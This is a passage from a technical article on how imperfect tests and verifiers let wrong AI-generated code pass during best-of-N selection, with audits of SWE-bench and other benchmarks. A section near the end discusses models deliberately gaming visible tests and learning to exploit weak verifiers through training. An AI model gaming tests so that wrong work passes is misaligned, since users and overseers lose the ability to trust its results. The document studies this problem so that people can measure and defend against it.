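Running more tests reduces this risk efficiently. Keeping it below 5% takes 59 tests for one output and 117 tests per output for 20, so 20 times as many attempts require only about twice as many tests each. If the fault is rarer and only 0.5% of tests reveal it, the user needs about ten times as many tests in both cases.

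The 20 outputs may include the same program more than once. Because Eniser and colleagues generate variants at random, the same faulty translation can fail on one attempt and pass on a later one. A harness can prevent this by saving every test that exposed a fault and running it on all later outputs.

### The optimizer's curse

Chance misses are a case of a more general effect. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate was too high, so the winning estimate is too high on average.

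In one of Smith and Winkler's examples, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. This disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the original article reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrected the average from 0.22 to 0.54 for options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. When they are three standard deviations apart, the average is only 0.07, because the best option nearly always has the highest estimate.

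A violation count is also an estimate of how often an output fails. If 20 outputs each fail 5% of possible tests, each should have 2.5 violations on average in 50 random tests, but the lowest of the 20 counts averages 0.2. Another 50 random tests of the selected output would find about 2.5 violations.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current version on a small set of questions. How much of the winner's lead is real depends on the ratio

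true variance / (true variance + noise variance).

For example, suppose the four versions' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the small question set adds noise with a standard deviation of 9. The ratio of true variance to total variance is 9 / (9 + 81), or 10%. The highest-scoring version leads the average version by about 9.8 points on the question set, but by only about 1 point in true accuracy.

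In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on the 16 questions the loop used than on questions it had never used. When the loop used 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. After the first round, most rewrites made the instructions worse. In the extreme case where every rewrite is equally harmful and each round uses new questions, the instructions would get steadily worse even though every accepted change looked like an improvement.

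### Specification gaps

If the test inputs contain no empty list, the `a[0]` translation of `largest` passes any number of return-value tests. Raising the test budget, even to 5,000, doesn't help, because it only produces more variants of the Java program, and the return-values property runs every program on the same ten or so inputs.

Tests can also miss a less obvious error caused by integer overflow. When a Java `int` goes above 2,147,483,647, it wraps around to a negative number, whereas a Python integer keeps growing. A line-by-line Python translation of a Java function that adds up a list therefore returns the wrong total when the sum passes that limit. If the test lists contain ten numbers between −100 and 100, the sum never exceeds 1,000, so both programs always return the same result.

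Whether a fault is a chance miss or a gap depends on how the harness generates its tests. If one list in 1,000 is empty, the `a[0]` translation can pass by chance, but more tests will eventually catch it. If the harness never generates an empty list, running more tests won't expose the fault.

Both causes contribute to the false-accept rate. Suppose 10% of a model's wrong outputs have faults that the properties don't cover, and 5% of tests reveal the fault in each of the others. With m tests, the false-accept rate is

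0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95^m.

That gives 16.9% with 50 tests, 10.5% with 100 and 10.0% with 500, and more tests can't bring it below 10%. With 100 tests, 95% of the wrong outputs that pass have a fault that no further test of the same kind could find.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared random verifier errors with a verifier that checks the wrong property. The verifier chose among 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics problems. A perfect verifier chose a correct answer for 77.2% of the problems. Reversing 10% of its verdicts at random reduced this to 53.1%, and reversing half reduced it to 21.1%, about the same as not selecting. A verifier that checked only the answer's format scored 21.3%. Repeating a check and taking a majority vote can cancel out random errors if they are independent, but repeating a format check doesn't help because it gives the same verdict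 every time.

A check is also useless for selection if it can't distinguish between the leading candidates. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about answers to questions on medical images. For code, if all 20 translations have the right number of loops, counting loops can't help find the correct one.

### A formula for the search

Iyengar gives an exact formula for how often this kind of selection returns a correct output. It uses two probabilities for a single attempt:

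- a is the probability that the output is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- s is the probability that the verifier accepts the output, whether or not it is correct.

If the model is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct outputs with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, then the probability that an output is both correct and accepted is a = t × p. The total probability that an output is accepted is s = a + f × (1 − p).

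Suppose the search stops at the first accepted output. For it to return a correct output on attempt k, the verifier must reject the first k − 1 outputs, which has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1), and then accept a correct one, which has probability a. Adding this up over N attempts gives the probability of success:

S_N = a + a(1 − s) + a(1 − s)² + … + a(1 − s)^(N − 1) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the probability that at least one output passes, and it approaches 1 as the search budget N grows. The factor a/s is the precision. It doesn't depend on N, so the probability of success can't exceed it.

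The made-up model from the earlier example is right 20% of the time, and its verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 15% of wrong ones, so a is 0.18, s is 0.30 and the ceiling is 60%. The search returns a correct output 18% of the time with one attempt, 50% with five and 58% with ten. Coverage keeps rising and reaches 99% at 20 attempts. That many attempts would almost always include a correct output, but the search often stops at a wrong one first.

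The same formula applies if the user makes all N attempts and picks one of the accepted outputs at random. Iyengar proves this by giving each output a random arrival time, so that the first accepted output to arrive is a random choice from all the accepted ones. Stopping at the first pass therefore saves the remaining attempts without reducing accuracy. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that with no limit on attempts, the search needs 1/s of them on average, which is 3.3 in this example.

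The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. Among accepted outputs, the ratio of correct to wrong is

(p / (1 − p)) × (t / f).

In the example, the odds that an output is correct start at 1 to 4. The verifier is six times as likely to accept a correct output as a wrong one, so the odds for an accepted output are 6 to 4, or a 60% chance of being correct. With the same verifier, an accepted output is much less likely to be correct on a hard task. If the model gets a task right only 2% of the time, the odds start at 1 to 49 and rise to 6 to 49, or an 11% chance.

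If t and f are equal, selection doesn't change the odds. This explains the result with half the verdicts reversed, because that verifier accepts correct and wrong answers equally often.

False acceptances do little harm when they are rare and the search is short. Iyengar shows that they lower the success rate by at most N × f compared with a verifier that never accepts wrong outputs, where N is the number of attempts and f is the false-accept rate. With 20 attempts and a false-accept rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most two percentage points. If the rate is 10% instead, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the loss, which can be large.

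### Easy and hard tasks together

The ceiling applies to one task, but most users have many tasks of varying difficulty. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks with probability 0.30 on each attempt and the other half with probability 0.02, and the verifier accepts every correct output and 10% of wrong ones. On an easy task, a is 0.30 and s is 0.37, so the precision is 81%. On a hard task, a is 0.02 and s is 0.118, so the precision is 17%. The table shows the results over all tasks.

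| Search budget | Tasks with a passing output | Correct | Wrong but passing | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 16% | 8% | 66% |
| 5 | 68% | 40% | 28% | 59% |
| 10 | 85% | 46% | 39% | 54% |
| 20 | 96% | 48% | 48% | 50% |
| No limit | 100% | 49% | 51% | 49% |

The search triples the number of correct programs, solving another 32% of the tasks. But a user who sees only the pass rate would think it had solved another 72%. Most of the benefit comes in the early attempts. Going from 10 to 20 attempts adds about 11 passing programs per 100 tasks, and only two of them are correct.

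Precision falls with more attempts even though it stays constant on each task. Easy tasks usually pass within a few attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks, where a passing program is much less likely to be correct. A program that passes on the first attempt is correct 66% of the time, compared with 25% on the tenth attempt and 17% on the twentieth. A search should therefore report the number of attempts with its output.

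Whether a larger budget is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Suppose a correct program earns one point, a wrong one that passes loses one point, and no program at all scores zero. The best budget is then four attempts, which earns 13 points per 100 tasks. Twenty attempts earn less than one point per 100 tasks, even if the attempts are free. A small budget can therefore be best, as Stroebl and colleagues found.

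### First pass or top score

Some verifiers give each output a score instead of accepting or rejecting it, and the user takes the output with the highest score. Iyengar shows that with enough attempts, the probability that this output is correct approaches the precision of the highest score level alone. This is because some output eventually reaches that level, and the user then always picks from it.

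Selecting the highest-scoring output can be better or worse than taking the first acceptable one. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and out of every 100 outputs, 8 get a high score, 22 a medium score and 70 a low score. The user accepts high and medium scores, and 18 of those 30 outputs (60%) are correct. Of the 8 with a high score, 6 might be correct (75%), or only 2 (25%), perhaps because some wrong outputs have features that the scorer overvalues.

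| Attempts | First accepted output is correct | Top score is correct, if 6 of 8 high scores are right | Top score is correct, if 2 of 8 high scores are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| 7 | 55% | 59% | 46% |
| 50 | 60% | 75% | 26% |

If high scores are misleading, making more attempts improves the chosen output at first and then makes it worse. With real scorers, choosing the top-scoring output can work well or badly. Iyengar found that choosing the output that one combined scorer rated highest beat judge models on mathematics problems but did worse than a single judge call on difficult science questions.

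When the score is a violation count, all outputs with zero violations tie for the best score. Choosing the best-scoring output then means choosing among the passing outputs, so the ceiling is again a/s.

### The output with the fewest violations

If no output passes, the search by Eniser and colleagues returns the one that violates the fewest properties. The formula counts this case as a failure, which is usually right for a user who wants to run the code. If the checks never reject a correct output, every output with a violation is wrong, including the one returned.

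The returned output can be correct only if the checks sometimes reject good code, as the properties about loops and conditionals do. Even then, it is unlikely to be correct. With the verifier that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 15% of wrong ones, 70 of every 100 outputs are rejected, and only 2 of those 70 (about 3%) are correct. Ranking the rejected outputs by violations may raise or lower the chance of returning a correct one. It lowered it when the `a[0]` translation ranked above the correct one-line version of `largest`.

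Luck also affects which output is kept as the best so far. Suppose a translation that fails 5% of possible tests has only one violation in its 50 tests. A later translation that fails 2% is better, but it can replace the first only if it has no violations, which happens 36% of the time. Hu and Tang call a similar effect "lock-in", where a version that got a lucky score is hard for later versions to beat. They couldn't establish how much it worsened their results.

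The fewest-violations output can still be a useful draft for a programmer to repair, but it shouldn't be counted with the passing ones.

### When attempts are not independent

Iyengar's formula assumes that attempts at a given task are independent and have the same values of a and s. Reruns at nearby temperatures can break both assumptions. Iyengar warns that the formula doesn't account for duplicate or nearly identical outputs, which may bias it, especially with many attempts.

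If the tests are fixed, a duplicate gets the same verdict as the original, so it adds nothing. Suppose 20 attempts at one of the hard tasks above produce only four different programs. If we treat these as four independent attempts, the chance of a pass is about 39%, compared with 92% for 20 independent attempts, and the chance of a correct result falls from 16% to 7%. If the tests are random, duplicates are harmful, because each rerun gives a faulty program another chance to pass without producing a new program that might be correct. The precision can then fall below a/s.

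The values of a and s can also change with the temperature, and then the order of the attempts matters. Suppose that at one temperature, 30% of outputs are correct and the verifier accepts only those. At a second temperature, 10% of outputs are correct and accepted, and 40% are wrong but accepted. With one attempt at each, a search that starts at the first temperature succeeds 37% of the time. A search that starts at the second succeeds 25% of the time, because 40% of the time it stops at a wrong output before trying the first.

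Wrong outputs on the same task may also share a fault, so that the verifier accepts all of them or none. The mixed example changes considerably if the average false-accept rate stays at 10% but the verifier accepts every wrong output on one task in ten and none on the rest.

| | Passing, 1 attempt | Correct, 1 attempt | Passing, 20 attempts | Correct, 20 attempts | Precision, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
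| Each wrong output has a 10% chance of passing | 24% | 16% | 96% | 48% | 50% |
| All wrong outputs pass on one task in ten | 24% | 16% | 70% | 62% | 88% |

In the second row, wrong programs pass on 8% of tasks however long the search runs, because on the vulnerable tasks the first output always passes and the search stops there. On the other tasks, no wrong program passes, so the search can continue until it finds a correct one. Iyengar's data on programming-contest problems partly fit this pattern, with a false-accept rate of zero on most problems and much higher rates on a few. The two cases give identical results after one attempt, so we can't predict how often a longer search will accept a wrong program from a false-accept rate averaged over single attempts.

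## Measured gaps between passing the checks and being correct

To find out how many passing programs are wrong, researchers apply a second, stricter check that was not used to select them. It may be a larger set of tests, a comparison with a reference solution, or a person reading the code. These checks are also imperfect, and the measured gap depends a good deal on which one researchers use.

### Early program repair

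The problem is older than language models. In automated program repair, a tool makes small changes to a faulty program and runs the tests on each version until one passes. Researchers call a change, or patch, "plausible" if it passes all the tests and "overfitting" if it passes but is still wrong. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) traces the first term to Qi and colleagues and the second to Smith and colleagues.

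*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 1,988 plausible patches from a tool called PraPR, of which only 83 (4%) are labeled correct. For two other tools, Long and Rinard found that wrong plausible patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Letting those tools search a larger space of changes slowed checking and altered which patches came up first. When the tools stopped at an early plausible patch, they found fewer correct repairs in the larger space than they had in the smaller one.

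Some patches passed because of faults in the test harness. Qi and colleagues reran archived patches and found that some failed the tests they were supposed to have passed. In one benchmark of bugs in the PHP interpreter, the harness used the patched interpreter to help determine whether the tests passed.

Better checks removed many bad patches but led to few additional correct repairs. Opad, a method that looks for crashes and memory errors, rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches. Adding it to a repair tool led to one more correct repair, since a check can't help when the tool never generates a correct patch.

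These ratios were measured on the old tools. A language model is right far more often on its first attempt, so the odds that a passing output is correct start much higher.

### Resampling against short test suites

Stroebl and colleagues asked whether a weak model could match a strong one by resampling until its program passed the tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same tasks. They sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task from each model at a temperature of 0.8. They used the original tests to select programs and the extended tests to check whether the selected programs were correct.

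Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the checks. That share limits the accuracy that resampling can reach, no matter how many samples are drawn. For some of the weaker models, the limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt.

Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. The difference between weak and strong models was larger on these tasks. Stroebl and colleagues had already removed 28 MBPP tasks on which every passing program from every model failed the extended tests, because the extended tests were probably at fault.

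They then gave one point for a correct program, subtracted a fixed penalty for a wrong program that passed the checks, and gave zero when no program passed. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they show, which come from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. The scoring did not count computation, so the limit came entirely from the wrong programs.

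A simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, with rates that Stroebl and colleagues measured on HumanEval+, helps to explain the low number. It treats 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The search stops at the first program that passes, which gives these results:

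| Attempt | Tasks on which it returns a correct program | Tasks on which it returns a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, the search should stop after two attempts, because the third returns more wrong programs than correct ones. If the harm is twice the benefit, one attempt is best. If it is more than about five times the benefit, it is better not to use the model at all.

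The best number of attempts varied a lot between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of passing programs that were wrong rose steeply with more attempts. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, it rose slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when a wrong program did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

There are other reasons not to use the number five in a search today. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and some may have been trained on the benchmarks' tests, a possibility Stroebl and colleagues did not investigate. People wrote the tests used for selection, whereas a user with a new task often has to rely on generated tests, which may miss different faults and may also reject correct programs.

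### What the wrong programs looked like

Several faults that Stroebl and colleagues describe are easy to miss on a quick reading. One task is to return the positive numbers in a list. A program from CodeGen-6B selected the right numbers but converted each one to an integer, so 2.5 became 2. This did not show up in the original tests because they contained only integers. Another task is to put a list of number words in numerical order, and Code Llama 7B's program dropped repeated words.

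Other cases are less clear. One program built a long string piece by piece and was counted as wrong because it exceeded the time limit on the larger inputs in the extended tests. For some inputs, the task description doesn't specify what should happen. On one task, some programs stopped with an error when given an empty list, while the extended tests required them to return an empty list. In a translation, the original program defines the correct behavior, so the `a[0]` version of `largest` is definitely wrong.

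Programs that passed only the original tests were also harder to read. When the prompt asked for a naming style, a comment on every line, or short lines, they complied less often than correct programs did. A passing program that ignores such instructions may need further checking.

### Why stronger models' mistakes pass more often

Iyengar calculated how often the original tests accept a wrong program. On HumanEval+, this false-accept rate rose with the model's accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between accuracy and false-accept rate was 0.97 across the 17 models on HumanEval+ and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP+.

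This result seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues, who found that passing programs were more likely to be correct when they came from stronger models. Iyengar presents the result as a replication of theirs, but Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong (one minus precision), not the share of wrong programs that pass (the false-accept rate).

One minus precision can fall while the false-accept rate rises, because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, and give them the two extreme false-accept rates:

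| Out of 1,000 programs | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all accepted | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong | 900 | 100 |
| False-accept rate | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong but accepted | about 14 | 31 |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

The false-accept rate is 21 times as high for the strong model as for the weak one. But the strong model's odds of writing a correct program are 81 times as high (9 to 1 instead of 1 to 9), so a program that passes the checks is still more likely to be correct if the strong model wrote it.

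The rate probably rises because weak models make crude mistakes. A program that doesn't run, or that solves the wrong problem, fails almost any test. A strong model's remaining mistakes are more often in special cases, which a short test suite may not cover.

For HumanEval and MBPP, Iyengar reused Stroebl and colleagues' programs rather than running new experiments. The results on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, are more independent. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs on the tests published with each problem and then on the full set of tests, and found the same ordering, though for only three models.

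The pattern also appears when reward models score the answers. On mathematics problems, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers at a fixed threshold when the answers came from Llama 3.1 70B than from the 8B version. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the number fell to 9 of 19, which is what chance would give. A pass-or-fail test has no threshold to adjust, so anyone who switches to a better model has to measure the test's false-accept rate again and can expect it to be higher.

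### Patches from coding agents

Most of the newer evidence concerns agents, which are models that can read and edit files and run commands over many steps. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 reported problems from open-source Python projects. The agent writes a patch for each problem, and the problem counts as solved if the patch passes the tests from the developers' fix.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, ran the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025 against stronger tests written by GPT-5. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code that the developers' fix affects but existing tests never run. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them.

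The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell to fifth. In one task, a Django function must give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other kinds of values, such as numbers, to text.

GPT-5 saw the developers' fix while writing the tests, so the tests could have rejected correct patches that differed from that fix. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where the new tests required an incidental detail of the developers' fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8%. Leaving out the 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15% of the total. Two of the researchers also read 100 rejected patches and found faulty logic in 47, an incomplete fix in 35, and smaller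 errors in the rest.

SWE-bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench Verified, but its tests were no better. The best agent solved only 46% of all SWE-bench Pro tasks. On 150 of those tasks, the stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

Other audits found smaller gaps. Wu, Feng and colleagues report on PatchDiff, a study of 877 passing patches from three systems. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed when the researchers ran all of each project's tests instead of a selection. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier manual analysis of 251 patches from an agent based on GPT-4, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed. These studies examined different patches, so the percentages don't show which agents were more reliable.

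The measured error rate depends on the second check, even when the patches are the same. *UTBoost* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to add model-written tests to SWE-bench. When Yu and colleagues ran those tests on their 11,041 patches, only 105 (less than 1%) failed. A low measured error rate may therefore mean only that the second check was weak.

*UTBoost* also found faults in how SWE-bench read its test results. The benchmark's software searched the log for the name of each test and sometimes mistook an ordinary message, such as "Tests altering of the primary key.", for a test name. Fixing this showed that 79 patches counted as passing on SWE-bench Verified were wrong, as were 64 on the smaller SWE-bench Lite. More tests or better properties would not have caught these patches, because the software was misreading the results it already had.

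For many patches, even careful readers can't tell whether the code is correct. PatchDiff generated inputs that made the patch behave differently from the developers' fix for 260 of the 877 patches. Researchers read 77 of these 260 and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain.

### Correct code that fails the tests

Tests can also reject correct outputs, and audits that count only wrong acceptances miss this. *Large Language Monkeys* reports that 122 test problems in CodeContests came with Python solutions known to be correct, and that for 35 of them the tests rejected at least one such solution. Some problems allow several right answers, but the tests accepted only one. Other tests used inputs that the problem rules out, such as zero where the description specifies a positive number.

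The second case is flaky tests, which give different results on the same code. They affected 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite and sometimes rejected the developers' own fix. Two of these problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a patch that doesn't sort the set passes on some runs and fails on others. A search makes this worse because it may produce the same patch repeatedly. If the patch passes 30% of the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten copies will pass.

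OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in 2026 and also found tests that were too strict. From the benchmark's 500 tasks, it chose 138 on which models had performed inconsistently, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. Some tests required a particular implementation, and others checked for things the problem description never mentioned. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that were likely to have problems.

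The findings of this audit and the one by Yu and colleagues can both be true, because a benchmark can accept wrong patches on some tasks and reject correct ones on others. A single set of tests can also make both errors.

When tests are imperfect, rejecting correct code makes a search more likely to return wrong code, because each extra attempt gives a wrong program another chance to pass. Stroebl and colleagues argue that rejecting correct proofs is harmless with a proof checker, since the model can try again. That holds because a proof checker never accepts a wrong proof in the meantime. The made-up verifier from earlier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 15% of wrong ones, so its precision is 60% with a model that is right 20% of the time. If it accepted only 45% of correct outputs and still 15% of wrong ones, its precision would fall to 43%.

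With few attempts, a strict verifier can also reject the only good output. Iyengar examined a model that scores an agent's patches on SWE-bench Verified. Submitting a single patch without a filter solved 32.5% of the tasks, while submitting it only if it scored at least 0.5 solved 25.1%.

Generated tests often have both kinds of error. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe an experiment on SWT-Bench in which 47.8% of the patches that passed a filter of generated tests were correct, but the filter kept only 20% of all the correct patches. A test suite that fails on the faulty code and passes on the developers' fix can still be poor at choosing among candidate patches. On SWEPatchTest, a collection of 82,579 candidate patches for 619 tasks, the generated tests in the best configuration met those two conditions for 59% of tasks. They also accepted every sampled patch labelled correct and rejected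 every one labelled wrong for only 9% of tasks.

### When the model can see the tests

The search over temperatures never reveals the tests to the model, so the model may write a program that happens to pass but can't tailor one to the tests. If the tests for `largest` include the list [3, 9, 4], a model given those tests could write a program that returns 9 whenever it receives that list. The temperature search would almost never produce this program, because the prompt doesn't mention those numbers.

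Feedback from failed tests falls between the two. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 repair tasks in which a model revised its patches using the results of generated tests, while other tests stayed hidden until the end.

| | Passed the visible tests | Of these, failed the hidden tests | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first patches | 229 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after revision | 251 | 64 | 25.5% |
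| GPT-4o, first patches | 176 | 58 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o, after revision | 198 | 71 | 35.9% |

Revision gave each model 22 more passing patches, but the number that also passed the hidden tests rose by only 8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9 for GPT-4o. Feedback did produce more correct patches, but well over half of the net gain in passes came from wrong ones. This can happen without the models trying to cheat, for example when a patch fixes only the case in the error message.

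The same study also gave the models the benchmark's real test for the reported fault. Some patches passed that test but broke other parts of the program, which hidden tests detected. Even a correct test therefore does not detect such damage if it covers only the reported fault.

Selecting from many attempts can increase the share of passing programs that deliberately game the tests, for the same reason that it favours other mistakes that pass. In an invented example, a model games the tests in 2% of attempts, and the tests catch all other mistakes. The model solves half of the tasks honestly in 30% of attempts and the other, harder half in 1%. With one attempt per task, 11% of the passing programs are gamed. If the model instead keeps trying until a program passes, 36% are gamed, because on the hard tasks a gamed program is twice as likely as an honest one to come first. The gamed share rises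 with more attempts whenever gaming is equally common on easy and hard tasks. It can fall if the model games the hard tasks so often that they pass sooner than the easy ones.

Hiding the tests may not remove the risk completely. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained with feedback from imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit their weaknesses. Yu and colleagues suspect that such training explains the many incomplete fixes they found, though they didn't test this. A model that has learned to exploit weak tests could write code tailored to typical tests without having seen the specific ones used.

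### Where selection brings real gains

Selection can still be useful. In the simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, a second attempt raises the share of tasks with a correct program from 56% to 64%, but it also leaves another 6% of tasks with a wrong one. Whether the second attempt is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program would do, and a user who reviews the code anyway may decide that it is.

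Larger budgets can also help when the tests rarely accept wrong programs. Iyengar used the published tests on CodeContests to select programs and the full tests to judge them. The method solved 2.9% of the problems with a budget equal to 4 samples from an 8-billion-parameter model, and 15.3% with a budget equal to 256. Part of the increase came because the larger budget allowed a larger model as well as more attempts.

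Several attempts from a cheap model can also beat one from an expensive model. In *Large Language Monkeys*, five attempts with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80. A single attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51, and one with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. This comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because the benchmark's tests both picked the successful patch and graded it, and a wrong patch is more likely to pass in five attempts than in one.

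Formal proofs avoid that problem. *Large Language Monkeys* also sampled 10,000 attempted proofs for each of 130 mathematics problems in Lean, a language whose proof checker verifies every step. With enough attempts, the small Llama-3-8B-Instruct proved more of the problems than GPT-4o did in one attempt. Every additional pass was a valid proof, so the user could keep searching for as long as they were willing to pay.

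The checker guarantees only that a program meets its formal specification, which someone still has to write correctly. If a specification for `largest` required only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list, a program that always returned 2147483647 would satisfy it.

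## How to check a selected output

More tests or fresh ones can catch a fault that the original tests missed by chance, but a fault that the specification doesn't cover needs a different kind of check.

### How many tests a search needs

Suppose every rerun produces a wrong program that fails a share q of all possible tests. One such program passes m independent random tests with probability (1 − q)^m. With N reruns, the probability that at least one of them passes is at most N times as large. To keep this below a chosen risk α, the user needs

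N × (1 − q)^m ≤ α,

and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/α)) / −ln(1 − q).

Each time the number of reruns doubles, keeping the risk of accepting a faulty program constant takes the same number of extra tests, about 14 for faults that fail 5% of tests. One program with such a fault passes 50 tests 7.7% of the time. Keeping the risk at 7.7% takes about 108 tests per program with 20 reruns and about 184 with 1,000.

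The user doesn't know q in advance, so they have to choose the rarest fault they want to catch. If that fault makes a program fail only 0.5% of tests, going from one rerun to 20 requires about 600 more tests per program.

Running fresh tests on only the selected program takes fewer tests than testing every program more. If 20 wrong programs each get 50 tests, at least one passes them all 80% of the time. Another 50 fresh tests on the selected program lower the risk of accepting a wrong one to about 6%. This takes at most 1,050 tests in total, compared with 2,160 for giving all 20 programs 108 tests each.

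The tests are no longer fresh if the user goes back for another program whenever one fails them. The search has then in effect run 100 tests on every program, and the risk over 20 programs is 11%. The final program then needs another fresh set of tests.

Fresh tests also show how reliable the program is. If it passes all 50 of 50 fresh tests, the user can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than 6% of such tests. If the 50 passes came from the search itself, and the search included 20 reruns, the user can only be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 11%.

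Fresh tests that compare return values take very little compute, because the user only has to run the Java and Python programs on new inputs. Each fresh test of the conditional search properties takes much more, because the model has to translate another variant.

### Checks of a different kind

To find specification gaps in a translation of `largest`, the user needs inputs chosen by hand, such as the empty list, a single number, repeated numbers and the largest and smallest integers Java can hold.

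Tests written by a model can share the program's mistake. *Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (He, Shao et al., 2025) gives the example of a function that splits a number into prime factors. For 12 it should return [2, 2, 3], but the model's program lists each factor once and returns [2, 3]. A test written with the same misunderstanding also has [2, 3] as its expected output, so the program passes. Checking that the factors multiply to the original number exposes the mistake, because 2 × 3 is 6, not 12.

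That rule isn't enough, since [3, 4] also multiplies to 12. The specification must also require every factor to be prime and the list to be in order, so that only one answer is possible.

Besides discarding properties that contradict the public examples, He and colleagues check whether each property rejects wrong answers from earlier versions of the program. Checking only that a property accepts correct answers would be a weak test. The public examples in their illustration, 10 and 7, have no repeated prime factors, so even the faulty program handles them correctly.

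A held-out check helps more if it doesn't miss the same faults as the original check. The made-up verifier accepts 18 correct outputs and 12 wrong ones out of 100. A second check with the same error rates but independent mistakes would leave about 16 correct outputs and 2 wrong ones, raising precision from 60% to 90%. Running the original check again on the same inputs would accept all 30 and leave precision at 60%.

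Adding judges of the same kind can make things worse. Iyengar compared a single call to a randomly chosen judge model with a majority vote of nine such calls. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, the vote raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, fell because wrong acceptances grew by a larger factor. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less and the vote helped.

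For code translation, the held-out check should also be impossible to pass vacuously. A single property with no "if" clause about the Python, such as "the Python compiles and returns the same values", ensures this.

### Planting faults to test the checks

Mutation testing measures how well a set of checks detects faults. The tester makes small changes to a working program and counts how many of the changed programs, called mutants, the checks reject. Someone translating `largest` doesn't need a correct Python version to do this, because they can change the Java and compare the mutants' results with those of the original.

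| Change to the Java program | Detected with [3, 9, 4], [7] and [−5, −2] | Detected after adding the empty list |
|---|---|---|
| Start from 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Replace `>` with `<` | Yes | Yes |
| Start from −1000 | No | Yes |
| Start from `a[0]` | No | Yes |
| Replace `>` with `>=` | No | No |

Only the empty list exposes two of the mutants, so the user learns that the three original lists are too few before the model has translated anything. The last mutant always returns the same result as the original program, so no test of return values could detect it. Testers call this an equivalent mutant, and someone has to recognise it to avoid looking for a gap in the tests that isn't there.

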